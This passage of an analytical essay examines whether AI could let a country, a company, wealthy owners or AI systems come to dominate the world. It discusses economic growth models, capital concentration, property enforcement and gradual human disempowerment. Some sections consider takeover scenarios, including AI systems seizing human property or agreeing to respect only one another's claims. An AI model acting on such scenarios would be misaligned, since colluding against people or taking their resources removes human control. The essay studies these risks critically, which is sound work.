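The United States now produces about 25 per cent of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72 per cent. But Britain took four centuries and started from a tiny share, so its rise is weak evidence that a country with a quarter of the total could do the same. An alliance could reach such a share sooner. On Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United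 Kingdom, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5 per cent between them, though they would lose that majority without Australia.

### Trade, supplies, copying and precedent

The formula treats each country as a separate economy, but countries trade. If the United States kept its 25 per cent of world output and cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The argument therefore depends on a country or bloc having more than half of world output. Such a country or bloc could refuse to trade and still come out ahead, so it could also insist on terms that kept it ahead.

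But no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and without ASML the United States would have to rediscover much of what the company knows. Davidson replies that the leader could bear the loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. He thinks it more plausible that the leader would reduce trade gradually, without its output ever falling. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader's output fell to a third of its earlier level and everyone else's fell to half, a leader with 60 per cent of world output would drop to 50 per cent and lose its majority.

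Davidson takes copying more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. More recently, the Chinese developers of the AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied American training techniques and improved on them. Other countries can take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy, and train their own AI on the answers of any model they can use.

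The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Suppose American companies sell AI services to German manufacturers. The AI shows German workers how to make robots in their existing factories, and those robots build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer, and customers might turn to Chinese AI instead. Davidson can imagine such a ban if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and extended the export controls on AI chips.

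Copying might be too slow to matter if the leader's AI did research a hundred times faster than people, while followers had only people to reverse-engineer the leader's products. But followers who could rent or build nearly equal AI would copy faster too. So the leader's advantage depends heavily on how long it can keep the best AI to itself.

Members of a winning bloc might also worry that some of them will later outgrow the rest. If 100 people each produce 1 per cent of output, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no bloc forms in the first place. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

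### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma's model gives a more detailed account of whether followers would catch up. It covers only the gaps between two blocs in AI quality, AI adoption, and hardware, so neither bloc needs a majority of world output.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, with strength β, and better AI spreads further through the economy, with strength ρ. The follower narrows the gap in quality by copying and the gap in use by adopting AI. The lead grows only if β times ρ is greater than the product of the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own. For example, if each gap would close at 20 per cent a year, the lead grows when β and ρ are both 0.3 (0.09 is more than 0.04) and fades when both are 0.1 (0.01 is less than 0.04). If AI improves itself strongly enough, the lead can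 grow even without this loop.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, drawing the unknown values at random from wide ranges. In just over a fifth of them, the lead was the kind that fades. Between 39 and 62 per cent of the simulations reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded.

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges he chose. In 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases, a lead in AI quality produced a larger lead, and his range built that assumption into about five-eighths of all draws. He based the top of the range on estimates by Davidson and a co-author of how much automated research would speed up AI progress, so the simulations are not independent evidence for Davidson's view.

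Sytsma also asked what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and access to hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but only 12 per cent of cases with it. Starting earlier raised the success rate in cases with self-improving AI to about 25 per cent.

### Resources in space

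Davidson also argues that a country could take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth has now. But a leader might not be able to take more than its existing share. If the United States produced 60 per cent of world output, other countries might expand into space at the same pace and leave it with 60 per cent of the new energy. They would have a strong reason to try to keep pace if they feared what the United States would do with a larger share. However, the first country to arrive might be able to keep the others out.

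Even dividing the solar system's energy among countries in proportion to their output could make a temporary lead last. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output when it reaches the limits of technology. Its growth slows, and the others catch up by copying its technology. But if it has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, the others still have only a tenth.

Claiming the solar system's resources works only while other countries respect the leader's claims or can't contest them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, and lawyers disagree about whether it also limits what they may extract. Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a route that breaks no international norms, but a race to claim the solar system might break some.

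### One company against the world

Davidson thinks it's surprisingly plausible, though unlikely, that a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would eventually give it nearly all the world's capacity for intellectual work. It would also have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up.

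Davidson puts the existing stock of capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly world output, so the company couldn't simply buy it. If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital with nine months left, and its robots and factories could double their own number every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, capital would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had first thought, because the company's AI might have improved well beyond AGI by then.

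The company would also need its government's tolerance. Davidson points out that the government would have very strong reasons to step in, because the company could convert its industrial strength into military power.

### The step to domination

The first four steps of Davidson's main argument are about a share of output, while the fifth is about control. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could override the decisions of every other country, but the growth formula doesn't cover whether any country has that power. When the leader's output goes to infinity, the laggard is three times as rich as it was at the start and still has its own courts, police and army.

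Davidson doesn't confuse the two senses, since he says at the beginning and end that he is setting aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. But this leaves a premise undefended, and anyone who wants to rely on his conclusion has to argue for it. Sytsma doesn't draw that conclusion. He writes that his idea of decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance", and that whether it leads to political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice.

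To get from output to domination, the argument needs three bridging premises:

- The leader can turn its output into enough force to overcome any resistance.
- Its rivals don't attack while they are still strong enough to stop it.
- The leading country or bloc acts as one party.

### Does output turn into force?

In 1820, China produced about a third of the world's output and Britain about 5 per cent, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Yet Britain won the First Opium War of 1839–42, took Hong Kong and made China open five ports to British trade. Much of China's output was food that its people ate, and the government collected only a little of the output in tax. China's navy had nothing to match the steam-powered gunboats that Britain sent up its rivers.

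Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that analysts make this kind of mistake whenever they measure power by total resources. A large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot, and a state can fight only with what is left over. Since nobody has full accounts for every country over two centuries, Beckley multiplies a country's total output by its output per person as a rough measure of its net resources.

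Beckley compared his measure of net resources with total output and with a standard index that combines population, industry and military strength, using wars and lesser disputes between 1816 and 2010. The blogger thirdwave (2021) explains the test in *The Power of Nations Code*, using Beckley's published data. For each war, Beckley calculated the starting side's share of the two sides' combined resources, then tested how well that share predicted whether that side won. Net resources predicted outcomes better than the other two measures.

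But Beckley's measure doesn't fully explain the Opium War. On Maddison's figures, it cuts China's lead over Britain in 1820 from about six to one in GDP to about two to one, and the two countries are roughly level by 1850. China would still have been ahead when the fighting began in 1839. Britain's ships and guns gave it an advantage that neither GDP nor Beckley's measure captures.

The Qing are also a poor model for Davidson's leader, which would have the most advanced technology as well as the most output. If two blocs had equal populations, a 99 to 1 lead in output would become 9,801 to 1 on Beckley's measure. So China's defeat refutes the general rule that the party with the most output wins, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that a country leading in both output and technology would win.

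Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. By 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small country. Daniel Kokotajlo uses these cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a takeover may not require starting with a large share of the world's power.

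Cortés's success looks less surprising given that nearly all the soldiers in his army were local allies with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox also killed a large part of the population during the war, and an epidemic had helped to start the civil war that divided the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Disease can't explain Afonso's conquests, but he took ports rather than the great states behind them.

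The three cases are also all successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. To know how often a small force wins, we would have to count failed expeditions like his. Kokotajlo admitted that he wasn't a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

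Even with these criticisms, the cases make it hard to treat force as proportional to resources. If a lead in technology and some willing allies can make up for a tiny share of resources, the leader in AI might dominate other countries long before it reached 99 per cent of world output. A small faction might also come to dominate the leading country itself.

### Would rivals wait, and would allies stay together?

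In the 60/40 example, the laggard would have plenty of time to act. The leader's output becomes infinite after about 33 years, and for the first 30 years the laggard still has at least 14 per cent of total output. A rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind would do better to fight early than late.

Japan's leaders reasoned this way in 1941. The United States had frozen Japan's assets that summer, cutting off most of its oil, and Japan's leaders expected their country to weaken relative to America each month. They attacked in December. The leading country in Davidson's scenario would also have to restrict trade, and its rivals might respond as Japan did. Sytsma's simulations suggest that rivals would have another reason to act quickly, since economic countermeasures work much less well once the gap has opened.

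Rivals might still wait, because they would be getting richer every year and could lose everything they had gained in a war. They might also be unsure for a long time whether the leader's growth would keep accelerating, because its share rises only from 60 to 69 per cent in the first 20 years.

The leader's side may not stay united either. The alliance in Davidson's example has the necessary output, but it consists of dozens of countries, and companies in any of them could profit by selling technology to outsiders. The United States could coordinate more easily on its own, but it has only half the output it needs. A single company could coordinate more easily still, but it has no army. A small group that took over the leading country could force everyone there to cooperate. The group would then dominate the world, including the country's other citizens.

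### When almost nobody else has anything

Someone could defend the step to domination by arguing that a large enough share of world output amounts to control. A country with 60 per cent of world output faces rivals who can resist it, but one with 99 per cent could spend 2 per cent of its output on its armed forces, which would be about twice what everyone else produces. Sytsma makes a similar calculation for hardware, in which a leader with a hundred times the follower's income invests a tenth of it and so spends ten times the follower's entire income every year. If nobody can resist such a country, whatever it chooses will happen, so it has control by definition.

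An overwhelming economic advantage has not always been enough to win a war. When the United States fought North Vietnam, it produced more than 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output, yet it couldn't keep South Vietnam's government in power. But North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese help, and the United States held back much of its strength, partly to avoid a war with those two countries. If one country produced 99 per cent of the whole world's output, the other countries would have no outside power to help them.

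Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for this defence, because a poor country can use them to deter a far richer one, as North Korea does. Growing richer doesn't reduce the number of people a warhead would kill. If the laggards' output had tripled, they could also afford more warheads and better places to hide them. The leader would need to stop nearly every missile, or move enough people and industry into space to survive retaliation.

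The defence therefore depends on what the leader's technology can do as well as on its share of world output. A country with a 70 per cent share and a reliable way to disable its rivals' weapons might be able to dominate them, while one with 99 per cent and no such technology might not. A country that had outgrown the world would probably be well placed to develop this technology, which makes Davidson's conclusion more plausible. But to conclude that the country could dominate the world, he would still need a military forecast like the one that adherents of the dominance doctrine make.

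## From owning most of the capital to controlling the future

Owners, like countries, might outgrow everyone else without taking anything from anyone. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything may end up belonging to whoever is richest then, or to their heirs. In their account, almost all income then goes to the owners of capital, which means everything productive other than labour, from scissors to data centres. Owners who save more and earn higher returns than others keep pulling further ahead.

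### When machines replace workers

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless a war, a spendthrift heir or strong redistribution interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because AI will change how capital and labour work together.

Capital and labour are gross complements if adding capital lowers capital's share of total income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. They are complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant σ, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),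 where K is capital and L is labour.

Suppose that capital now receives a third of income, and that capital per worker rises a hundredfold while technology stays the same:

| Elasticity | Capital's share of income | Total income from capital | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | falls to 0.5% | falls by 98% | grow 2.2-fold |
| 2 (substitutes) | rises to 83% | grows 40-fold | grow 4-fold |

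Trammell and Patel illustrate the first row with a desert in which a few people own every oasis. Each owner gains by digging another one, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. Machines have worked the same way, because a machine is not much use without a worker. Most of the evidence supports this view of the past. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent, and a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

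Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so capital's share would rise towards 100 per cent. Restrepo (2025) reaches the same result in a model where computing power can do all economically valuable work. In his model, labour's share of income goes to zero, but wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace a worker. Trammell and Patel also say that wages could be very high after full automation. Workers can receive a much smaller share and still earn more than before, as in the second row of the table.

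### How unequal ownership could become

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income figure would also rise to about 0.75.

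Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which would gain less value from automation than company shares would. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of all household-owned public shares, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

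The rich tend to save more, and they can buy into investments that are closed to small savers. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and many AI companies are private. Today people without capital can catch up by saving from their wages, and poor countries by giving their workers better machines. Neither would work once labour earned almost nothing compared with capital.

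Small differences in saving would then be enough to concentrate wealth. Suppose two equally rich families earn 20 per cent a year, and one saves 90 per cent of its income while the other saves 70 per cent. Their wealth grows at 18 and 14 per cent, so the thriftier family holds 99 per cent of the total after about 115 years, if growth can last that long.

The most patient family in Ramsey's and Becker's models also ends up with all the capital, but the other families still have their wages. Trammell and Patel add that investors must take the right amount of risk. The long-run winners follow something close to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Unlike Dave, Carol was following this rule when she bet 60 per cent of her money on a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads.

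### A rising share and a share of 100 per cent

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly increase capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either people would have to lose their comparative advantage in every task, or capital would have to keep growing without limit.

Capital grows without limit only if one more machine always earns enough to make saving worthwhile. Its return has to cover both the machine's loss of value and the saver's impatience, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Rapid progress makes machines more useful, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value each year and savers want 3 per cent, every new machine has to earn at least 33 per cent a year. If returns fall below that, people stop adding capital, and its share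 might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

Capital that doubled every year, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, would easily meet this requirement for a while. Meeting it would be harder once land, energy or materials ran short. Trammell and Patel accept that if robot factories and solar panels filled the world, natural resources would presumably earn all the income in the end. In that case the winners might be landowners rather than robot owners.

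Albrecht also argues that the remedy Trammell and Patel propose, a steep worldwide tax on capital, would hurt workers for as long as people still worked. Savers who insist on a certain return after tax would invest in fewer machines, which would lower wages.

### From belonging to controlling

Trammell and Patel argue that "approximately everything will eventually belong to" the wealthiest people at the time of the transition, or their heirs, if AI helps make the world more stable, the rich do not become unusually generous, and no tax on capital stops them. Patel's summary, written when he shared their essay, is much less guarded. He expects full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

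Patel may only mean that the descendants will own the galaxies, since people in finance often use "control" to mean ownership, as Blume and Easley do. But a reader could easily take him to mean that the descendants will decide what happens there. For that to follow from ownership, somebody would have to enforce their claims, however large those became, and the descendants would have to be able to direct what they owned. They would also need enough political and military power to stop a government from taking it.

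Trammell and Patel assert the last of these premises in passing, writing that highly concentrated ownership of capital would bring "a worrisome concentration of political and military power". But they also hope that voters will tax the owners, which can work only if the owners' political power is far from complete.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if nobody needed human workers. Some economists argue that democracy spread because industry depended on large numbers of workers who could organise, so it might disappear along with their jobs. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also get power from being able to destroy things, and AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope a society could give everyone enough of this power to demand a say without giving anyone enough to ruin the world.

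A critic who replied below the essay argued that biological weapons would be a weak threat against a state that ran mostly on machines, because they kill people. The critic added that if the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep its population small or closely guarded.

The owners could also undermine a tax without controlling the government. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she makes all her new investments in the other country and earns 5 per cent a year, it takes about a decade for that country to have twice as much of her capital as the one that raised its tax. If she earns 100 per cent, it takes no more than a year. Owners who can threaten to leave this quickly have something close to a veto over taxes, unless governments agree to tax them everywhere.

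### Who would enforce the claims?

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion about ownership obviously follows if we grant all their assumptions, including the unstated ones. The assumptions he lists include that people remain the main holders of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions when machines are far cleverer than them, and that others respect private property forever and at any scale.

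He quotes several writers who reject the assumption about property. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a legal claim over a superintelligence to an index card with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon, which somebody waves at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, points out that property has not survived past changes of this size.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit explains why owning most of the capital might not mean controlling the future. His *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), which names Trammell's essay as one of its targets, observes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or company. The right means something because the state can find out who has broken the rules, has the force to stop them, and is willing to use that force on the owner's behalf. Assuming that property will be secure therefore means assuming a good deal about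 who governs.

Kulveit warns that the uncertainty in such assumptions compounds. If an analysis depends on ten of them, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that all ten are right. At 60 per cent each, the three premises that lead from owning galaxies to controlling them would have about a 22 per cent chance of all being right. That calculation treats the premises as independent, but they probably aren't, because a state loyal to the owners would both enforce their claims and leave their wealth alone.

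Distance makes enforcement even harder. Mowshowitz asks how anyone could tax a galaxy, and an owner who wanted to direct one would have a similar problem. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so the owner would wait about five million years for a reply to an instruction. She could send AI systems to act for her, but she would have to rely on their loyalty.

Loyal systems are also the best reason to think that property might survive. In a discussion of Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies*, one commenter argues that an AI would redistribute everything only if its developers had designed it to pursue the moral good in general, which companies have little reason to do. An AI that follows its company's specification might well leave existing property in place. Whoever wrote the specification would then have made the decision that mattered most to the owners.

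### Giving property to AI systems

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would have their own reasons to respect human property if they could own some themselves. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of wealth in Alaska. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody anywhere would trust property rights afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. If a group of AI systems seized everything people owned, each system would likewise have to worry about being next.

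Suppose AI systems own 90 per cent of everything and people own 10 per cent. If the systems took the human share and divided it among themselves, each would become about 11 per cent richer. If they care only about the average result, this isn't worth doing when it gives each of them more than a 10 per cent chance of losing everything later. If people own only 1 per cent, a chance of more than 1 per cent is enough to deter the systems. Human property might therefore be safer when there is less of it to take, but people who owned only 1 per cent would not control the world.

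Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if a single AI suddenly surpassed everyone else, because it would have no equals to fear. He puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that could cause this at 5 to 10 per cent. His argument would also fail if AI systems could agree to respect one another's property but not people's. Lermen expects this to happen, since people would not be parties to the agreement. Assadi replies that if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually and work in mixed organisations with people, none of them will find it easy to treat people's property differently from that of AI systems.

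He points out that even conquerors have usually left the conquered some of their property. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. The clearest exception he knows is Tasmania, where British settlers took everything from a people who had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had far worse technology. He thinks human property would be most at risk if a powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly.

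Another of his examples supports only half of his argument. After the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops between 1918 and 1921, the Russian economy collapsed, and Lenin had to allow some private property again. This shows that mass confiscation damages the economy, but the Bolsheviks tried it anyway and governed for another seventy years.

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* also proposes that AI systems be able to own property, make contracts and sue. It argues that under present law, people and AI systems would each do best to disable the other first, even though fighting would leave both worse off. If AI systems had these rights, the two sides could build up a series of small trades that neither would want to end. According to Assadi, this proposal assumes that AI systems will want to buy human labour, while his own is meant to work even if nobody does.

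### If AI systems own everything instead

Mowshowitz argues that AI systems with property rights would invest better than people and so end up with "control over all the capital, and the robots, and everything else". *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* explains how AI systems might get the capital even if people owned all of it at first. New sectors grow fastest, and existing owners rarely capture all the gains. If 1 per cent goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If half goes to newcomers, which is closer to the essay's view of what happens now, the original owners have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

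This argument is about share of capital, and it has the same gap as the argument that people will be in charge because they will own the capital. If people own 95 per cent of the capital but AI systems run the courts, the army and the power stations, the owners depend on those systems to respect their claims. If AI systems own 95 per cent but people run the courts and the army and can shut down the data centres, a parliament could tax the systems or take their property. In a discussion of the essay *Beyond Control*, one reader asks why people wouldn't pass a law to confiscate the wealth of AI systems. Another answers that after enough trade, people would lose more than they gained by doing so. That might be a good reason not to confiscate the wealth, but people would still be the ones deciding.

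The decline of the landowning aristocracy suggests that owning most of the capital may not secure lasting control, whether the owners are humans or AI systems. The aristocracy held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet within one or two centuries it was at best a minor force. In a reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader objects that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest. The same could be true of AI systems that owned most of the world's capital.

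Mowshowitz could reply that owners this rich, whether people or machines, would soon take over the courts and the army. He thinks the best reason to worry about extreme inequality is that enough wealth turns into power. How often that happens is a factual question, and political scientists have studied it among people.

### What affluent Americans get from their government

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to American policy that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated the level of support among people at the median income and among people at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups and whether the government adopted each change within four years.

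They then estimated the effect of each group's preferences, holding the others' constant. An estimate of 1 would mean that going from the least support to the most made adoption certain. The estimates were 0.76 for affluent Americans, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people with middle incomes, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when a fifth of affluent Americans favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four-fifths did.

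Critics found the evidence that America was an oligarchy much weaker than newspapers had reported. The preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans were closely correlated (0.78), so it is hard to separate their effects. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted how often each group got the outcome it wanted. Majorities of both groups had wanted the same outcome on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time, or about 98 wins to 87. In 185 tosses of a fair coin, a gap at least that large would occur nearly half the time.

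Replying to a similar criticism, Gilens said that people who get what they want only because the rich agree with them have "democracy by coincidence" and would lose as soon as the rich wanted something else. In the AI case, owners who lived entirely on capital and citizens who lived on public payments would disagree sharply about taxing capital. Support for the 185 disputed proposals differed by only about 11 percentage points on average between the two income groups, so these proposals are weak evidence about conflicts of that kind.

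The study also provides little evidence about the very rich. The 90th percentile of income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and more than 30 million Americans were at or above that level, so the data would not reveal a preference shared by only a few billionaires. Even in the original estimates, the three groups' preferences together accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government adopted, which leaves a great deal to other causes.

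### The richest man in Russia

States sometimes overrule even the very rich. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest person in Russia, with a fortune that *Forbes* soon afterwards put at $15 billion. His oil company, Yukos, produced about a fifth of the country's oil. He funded opposition parties and publicly challenged President Vladimir Putin about corruption.

That October, armed agents arrested him at an airport in Siberia. The government then claimed more than $20 billion in unpaid taxes from Yukos and auctioned Yukos's largest production company to a previously unknown firm. The state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to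 pay.

Khodorkovsky's lawyers, money and friends in parliament could not protect him from a government that controlled the police and the courts. Many other rich Russians kept their fortunes by staying out of opposition politics, so they had wealth but little say over the state that protected it.

But Khodorkovsky's fortune was only about 3 per cent of what Russia produced in a year. A family that owned 99 per cent of the world's capital could pay for a larger army than any government, like the country that produces 99 per cent of the world's output. The country would already have an army, though, while the family would have to raise one under governments that could see what it was doing. Those governments would have every reason to stop the family while it was still only as rich as Khodorkovsky.

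If AI systems did the work of soldiers and police, the result might depend on whose orders they followed. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, says governments would probably step in and tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats. It suggests that governments should already be checking what AI companies' specifications tell their models to do if the company and the government disagree. If Khodorkovsky had owned the systems sent to arrest him, such a specification might have determined whether they arrested him.

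## Which kind of dominance would make a catastrophe

People who warn of catastrophe from AI may mean human extinction, the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, or the loss of most of the value the future could hold. These outcomes don't always occur together. People living comfortably under the permanent rule of machines would have lost the ability to steer their future without going extinct. People who kept full control of their future might still waste most of its value. Extinction would normally end humanity's control of the future too, though Bales points out that people could leave behind a plan for AI systems to carry out. A future without people might still hold a great deal of value if the AI systems in it led good lives.

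A kind of dominance is necessary for a catastrophe if the catastrophe can't happen unless some party has that kind of dominance, and sufficient if the catastrophe must follow once a party has it. The party could be an AI system, a company, a state or a group of people, but not humanity as a whole.

### Extinction by a party with almost nothing

Suppose a group with $4 million creates a disease that kills everyone. If the world's capital is worth about $400 trillion, as Davidson estimates, the group owns one part in 100 million of it. A group therefore doesn't need a large share of the world's capital to cause extinction.

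Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report warnings that AI could help non-state groups invent new biological weapons. They don't claim that such a weapon could kill everyone, which would be much harder to establish. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an argument for extinction therefore has to explain why nobody would survive. The example of the small group doesn't explain this and shows only that causing extinction is compatible with owning almost nothing.

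The group would not need control over humanity's survival either. Suppose the police could have stopped the group by raiding its laboratory but didn't notice in time. The outcome depended on what the police did, so the group didn't control it, and it had no veto over the raid. An accident in the same laboratory could have killed everyone without anybody choosing it.

The group shaped the long-run future, but no single party in it needs to have done so. If a second laboratory was about to release the same disease by accident a week later, neither laboratory made a lasting difference by itself, although the two together did.

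None of the four kinds of dominance guarantees extinction. Someone with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, or with the power to kill everyone, might leave people alone. Several states can deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, and humanity has so far survived alongside them. And the smallpox campaign changed the long-run future by saving lives.

### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Humanity might lose the ability to steer without any attack or accident. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary competition could bring this about, even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system plans to seize power. They make six claims:

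1. People influence large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep the systems this way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
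4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system can spread to others, as when a company uses its money to influence laws and the laws then make it richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

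Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may get richer through investments or government payments, while AI systems control a growing share of the economy. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

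Kulveit and colleagues argue that relative disempowerment alone would be a disaster. Even if nobody's quality of life fell, they write, it would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards its own ends. Being unable to direct most resources is certainly a loss of steering, but whether it is also a loss of value depends on what people would have done with the resources and what AI systems do with them instead.

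### From a falling share to lost influence

The argument is incomplete without a reason why people would lose influence as they do a smaller share of the work. A worker who loses her job still has her vote, and a parliament can still pass laws when machines do the factory work.

Kulveit and colleagues support this step by arguing that institutions serve people largely because the institutions depend on them. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and even a dictator depends on police who might refuse to shoot. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that these needs pushed states to educate their citizens and give them political rights.

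Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue by taxing wages, and a general strike stops half of all paid work. The strike costs the government 40 per cent of its revenue while it lasts. If automation later reduces wage taxes to 2 per cent of revenue, the same strike costs only 1 per cent. The strikers still have their votes, but they have lost most of their power to make the government listen between elections, or hold elections at all.

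The best evidence for the mechanism comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Such a government can manage without taxing most of its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still taxes wages and employs human officials. Its case therefore suggests that good institutions can survive when a state needs its citizens somewhat less, but doesn't show whether they would survive if the state hardly needed them.

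The mechanism also makes some obvious remedies look risky. A state could tax the profits of AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and a state that no longer needed their taxes would have less reason to listen to them.

People could also lose influence while still taking part in the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models, considers teams of people and AI that outcompete people working without AI. If the people in these teams stop acting on their own values, important work could drift away from what humans want even though a human is involved in all of it. Deferring to AI has this effect only when it distorts people's beliefs or values, or leads them to act in ways that aren't really their own.

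### Would people let it happen?

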